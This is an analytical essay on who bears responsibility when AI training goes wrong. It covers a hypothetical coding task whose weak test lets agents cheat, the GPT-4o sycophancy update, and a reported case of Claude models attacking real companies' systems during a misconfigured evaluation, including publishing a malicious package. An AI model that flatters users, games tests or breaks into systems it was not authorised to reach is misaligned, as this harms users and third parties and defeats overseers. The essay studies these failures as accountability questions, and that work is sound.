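The condition doesn't specify whose reasons should count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under human control and still serve bad aims, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't follow the laws of war. An agent could likewise respond perfectly to the shop owner's reasons while overcharging customers.

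The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an organisation can fail to meet this condition without anyone meaning harm. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The organisation has people who understand the weapon and people who are willing to answer for its use, but no one who fits both descriptions.

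Responsibility can also be traced back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time she crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving. Similarly, the designer of the delivery-charge task may not have foreseen an exception for 30 kilograms, but people who build coding tasks know that agents exploit weak tests. A designer who trains an agent against a test that nobody could properly check is therefore responsible for taking that risk.

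This reply to Matthias could imply that designers deserve blame whenever a reward rule fails. A driver can easily avoid drinking, but every reward rule leaves something out, and a designer who waited for a perfect one would never train anything. Answering for a risk therefore can't always mean deserving blame for it. Whether the designer deserves blame seems to depend on what safer options there were, what a better check would have required and how bad a failure could be. Designers need to take less care when the risk is an undetected cheat on a sealed copy of a shop's program than when an agent might attack a real company.

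Matthias allows in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning, but adds that no safer kind of lift may exist. He also notes that society can share the cost through insurance or taxes when nobody is at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of liability require only that a person or firm had causal control over the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention. A developer could therefore have to compensate a victim even if none of its staff had done anything wrong.

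### One flawed task and five people

Most training tasks involve several people. Suppose a contractor writes the delivery-charge task with a single test, for a 30-kilogram parcel. A vendor sells the task to an AI developer as part of a large set. The developer's environment owner, the employee responsible for that set, adds it to a training run. A monitor flags some attempts, and a reviewer dismisses the flag as a false alarm. An executive then approves a model for release that has learned to satisfy tests instead of repairing faults.

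| Person | What they knew | What they probably didn't know | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | The test checks only one weight | How anyone would use the task | Add a second weight |
| Vendor | Agents exploit weak tests | How the developer would use the task | Reject the task until the test caught a wrong repair |
| Environment owner | The test would supply rewards in a real run | The test's weakness, unless they read it | Run trial attempts and leave the task out |
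| Reviewer | The monitor had found something suspicious | Whether this flag was a false alarm | Hold the task back until someone had read the attempts |
| Executive | The finished model's test results | That the task existed | Delay the release and ask for tests of this kind of cheating |

The contractor is the person most likely to know about the flaw, and could have fixed it in a few minutes. But a contractor paid by the task has little reason to expect blame for a model's behaviour months later. Even the vendor may not know how customers use its environments. Barber and Denain asked one founder how much customers use environments for reinforcement learning and how much they use them to produce verified examples for a model to imitate. The founder said this would be hard to answer. The difference matters because a person who verifies examples may notice the exception for 30 kilograms, whereas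 a reward rule with one test will keep reinforcing it.

The executive, by contrast, expects to answer for the model but has never heard of the task. The same split exists between the programmers and the commanders.

The environment owner has the best chance of meeting both parts of the tracing condition, because the owner knows that the test will supply rewards, can read the test and can remove the task. But an owner with 500 tasks who spent 20 minutes on each would need about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. If the developer allows two days, the owner is nominally responsible for the tasks but can't understand most of them.

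More people in the chain help only if they check the test. Suppose each of the four people after the contractor reads it independently and has a 50% chance of noticing the flaw. The flaw would get past all four one time in 16. If three of them skipped the check because they assumed the fourth would do it, the flaw would get through half the time.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar problem in aviation. A pilot has a duty to check the aircraft's systems before relying on them, or to have someone else do it, but also has to trust engineers and mechanics. The designers therefore have a duty to make the check practical. Similarly, the contractor for a training task could write a short note on what the test covers and what it leaves out. An owner who read "checks one weight only" would know at once what to fix.

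When a language model writes the task, there may be no contractor who knows about the flaw. The model could write the same kind of note, but it can't take responsibility for it. The developer's staff then have to understand the tasks themselves, at least by reading a sample. If they train on thousands of tasks that nobody has read, the decision to do so is the clearest thing to hold someone responsible for.

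### Blame and the nearest person

After something goes wrong, an investigator would probably find the reviewer first, because a log records who dismissed the flag. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns against ending the investigation there. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a person with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

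One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers reported the accident as human error. But the control room had no direct indicator for the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident but kept the reactor running.

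Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to an account that leaves out the people who designed the control room, ran the plant and regulated it. The reviewer in the training example made a mistake too, but a fair investigation would also ask who chose a monitor that raised so many false alarms, and how many flags the reviewer had to judge in a day. Anthropic's account of reviewers who dismissed correct flags doesn't give their workload, so an outsider can't tell how much of the fault was theirs.

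### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this mainly to the reward. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

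OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them, so a problem can go unseen until they are combined. To use invented numbers, an honest answer might score 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher on the primary signal alone, but the flattering one scores higher if both signals count equally. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it uses.

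| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Suppose two teams each propose adding 20 percentage points to the weight on user approval. The honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one when either team tests its change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher when both changes are made.

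OpenAI tested the combined model before release, and the results looked good in both its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. But none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had gone into the reward, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the reward rule used to train it.

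The only check that picked anything up was an informal one, in which some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Those impressions were OpenAI's only grounds for holding back the update, and it released the update because users seemed to like it, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

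Matthias's argument has little force here. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. It could also have taken the safer option of leaving the existing model in place. In its defence, the testers hadn't named sycophancy. Some were more worried about tone and style, and a company that cancelled every release that felt slightly off might never release anything. But the testers' unease was a reason to look for what the measurements had missed, and sycophancy would have been an obvious thing to test for.

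The users who pressed the thumbs-up button were closest to the faulty signal, but they couldn't have known that their ratings would weaken another part of the reward. OpenAI didn't blame them and accepted responsibility for interpreting their feedback. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the numbers look good. OpenAI's account uses "we decided" without identifying who made the final decision, so an outsider can hold the company responsible but can't check whether any one person met the tracing condition.

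### A misconfigured evaluation

Responsibility is harder to assign when two organisations share the work. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. All three incidents happened in evaluations that Anthropic ran with an outside partner, Irregular.

In each evaluation, the model had to find a piece of secret information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither knew about the connection.

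The models behaved differently once they were online:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it recognised at some point that the company was real, but carried on. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry for the Python programming language. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
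- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Neither organisation intended any of this, but both were in a position to prevent it. Anthropic says that either could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that checking every route to the internet beforehand or watching the runs live would have helped. There was plenty of time to watch, as the runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic's later account. Anthropic could reasonably have relied on its partner's engineering if somebody had inspected it, but nobody had verified that the environment was sealed.

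Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This avoids shifting the blame onto Irregular or whichever engineer set up the network. Anthropic also describes its approach as a blameless review, in which people aren't punished for mistakes so that they will be more willing to report them. But Anthropic can take charge of the fixes without accepting liability, and it doesn't say in the post who will cover the costs to the companies that the models attacked.

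The misconfiguration also explains only part of what happened. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of this view and found that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless about possible harm.

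The assessment was most critical of Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from points within the original run and edited the evidence it saw. When the edits made a simulation seem less likely, the model wrote more often that it might do real harm, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped the attack by chance, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran it.

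Irregular had no part in training these models, so it can't answer for their recklessness. Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. This is close to the case that worried Matthias, since a model learned something harmful and its makers can't say which reward caused it. But Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both faults in earlier models. The company couldn't have predicted the package on PyPI, but it knew enough about the models to see why the environment had to be sealed. It also ran them without the safeguards that would normally have blocked such attacks.

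Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated. Prompts should also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If a claim is false, as it was here, a model may treat anything it reaches as part of the exercise, but an instruction still applies when the network is misconfigured.

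### What developers have to write down

Investigators can trace a decision more easily if somebody recorded it at the time. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes that developers keep a document describing what a system is optimising for and update it as the system changes. The companion white paper by Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), discusses the design choices involved and a risk associated with each, including reward hacking. The choices include how far ahead the system should look, what it gets rewarded for, what information it receives and whether several agents train together.

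For the GPT-4o update, a useful entry might have included three points: OpenAI was adding users' ratings to the reward, it assumed users would mark down bad answers, and that assumption would fail if users preferred flattery. Anyone who wrote down the third point would probably have asked for a sycophancy test. For the delivery-charge task, the entry would list the owner and the fact that the test covers one weight.

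A Reward Report is voluntary, and a developer could fill one in carefully and still ignore it. Writing one for a training run with thousands of environments would also take a lot of work, so a developer might write full entries for the main reward signals and a line or two for each environment.

In the European Union, the AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what providers of general-purpose AI models must document. They must describe the training process, with "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". They must also state what they designed the model to optimise for and, where applicable, how its various parameters matter. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, providers must add details of their evaluations and of changes such as alignment training.

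This is the closest the Act comes to a duty to document a reward rule, but it covers what a developer designed the model to optimise for, which may differ from what the rewards actually favoured. OpenAI could truthfully have written that it designed GPT-4o to give correct, safe and helpful answers that users like, without revealing that one reward signal had weakened another.

The quoted words also don't mention environments or graders. A regulator might read "key design choices" as covering how a developer selects and checks them, but the developer could then comply by giving a general description, without revealing that a particular task has only one test. The annex requires information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", which gives providers further room to decide how much to include. It also doesn't require them to name the person who approved a reward signal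 or dismissed a warning about it.

The documentation isn't public either. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must supply it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing these models. The duty has applied since August 2025. A company attacked by an AI agent couldn't use Annex XI to demand the documentation.

The Act does give the Commission a power closer to an audit. If the documents aren't enough to show whether a provider has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model and request access to it. But this is an investigation that officials must decide to open, not a regular inspection of training environments. An evaluation of the finished model might show that it cheats on tests, but tracing the cheating to its source would require the tasks, the graders and the records of who had reviewed them.

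Anthropic has agreed to a more thorough review of its own incidents. Its contract with METR, which initially runs for eight weeks, gives the evaluator wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. METR can therefore ask staff what they knew and when, which documentation alone may not reveal. METR has this access because Anthropic chose to grant it, and another developer could refuse.
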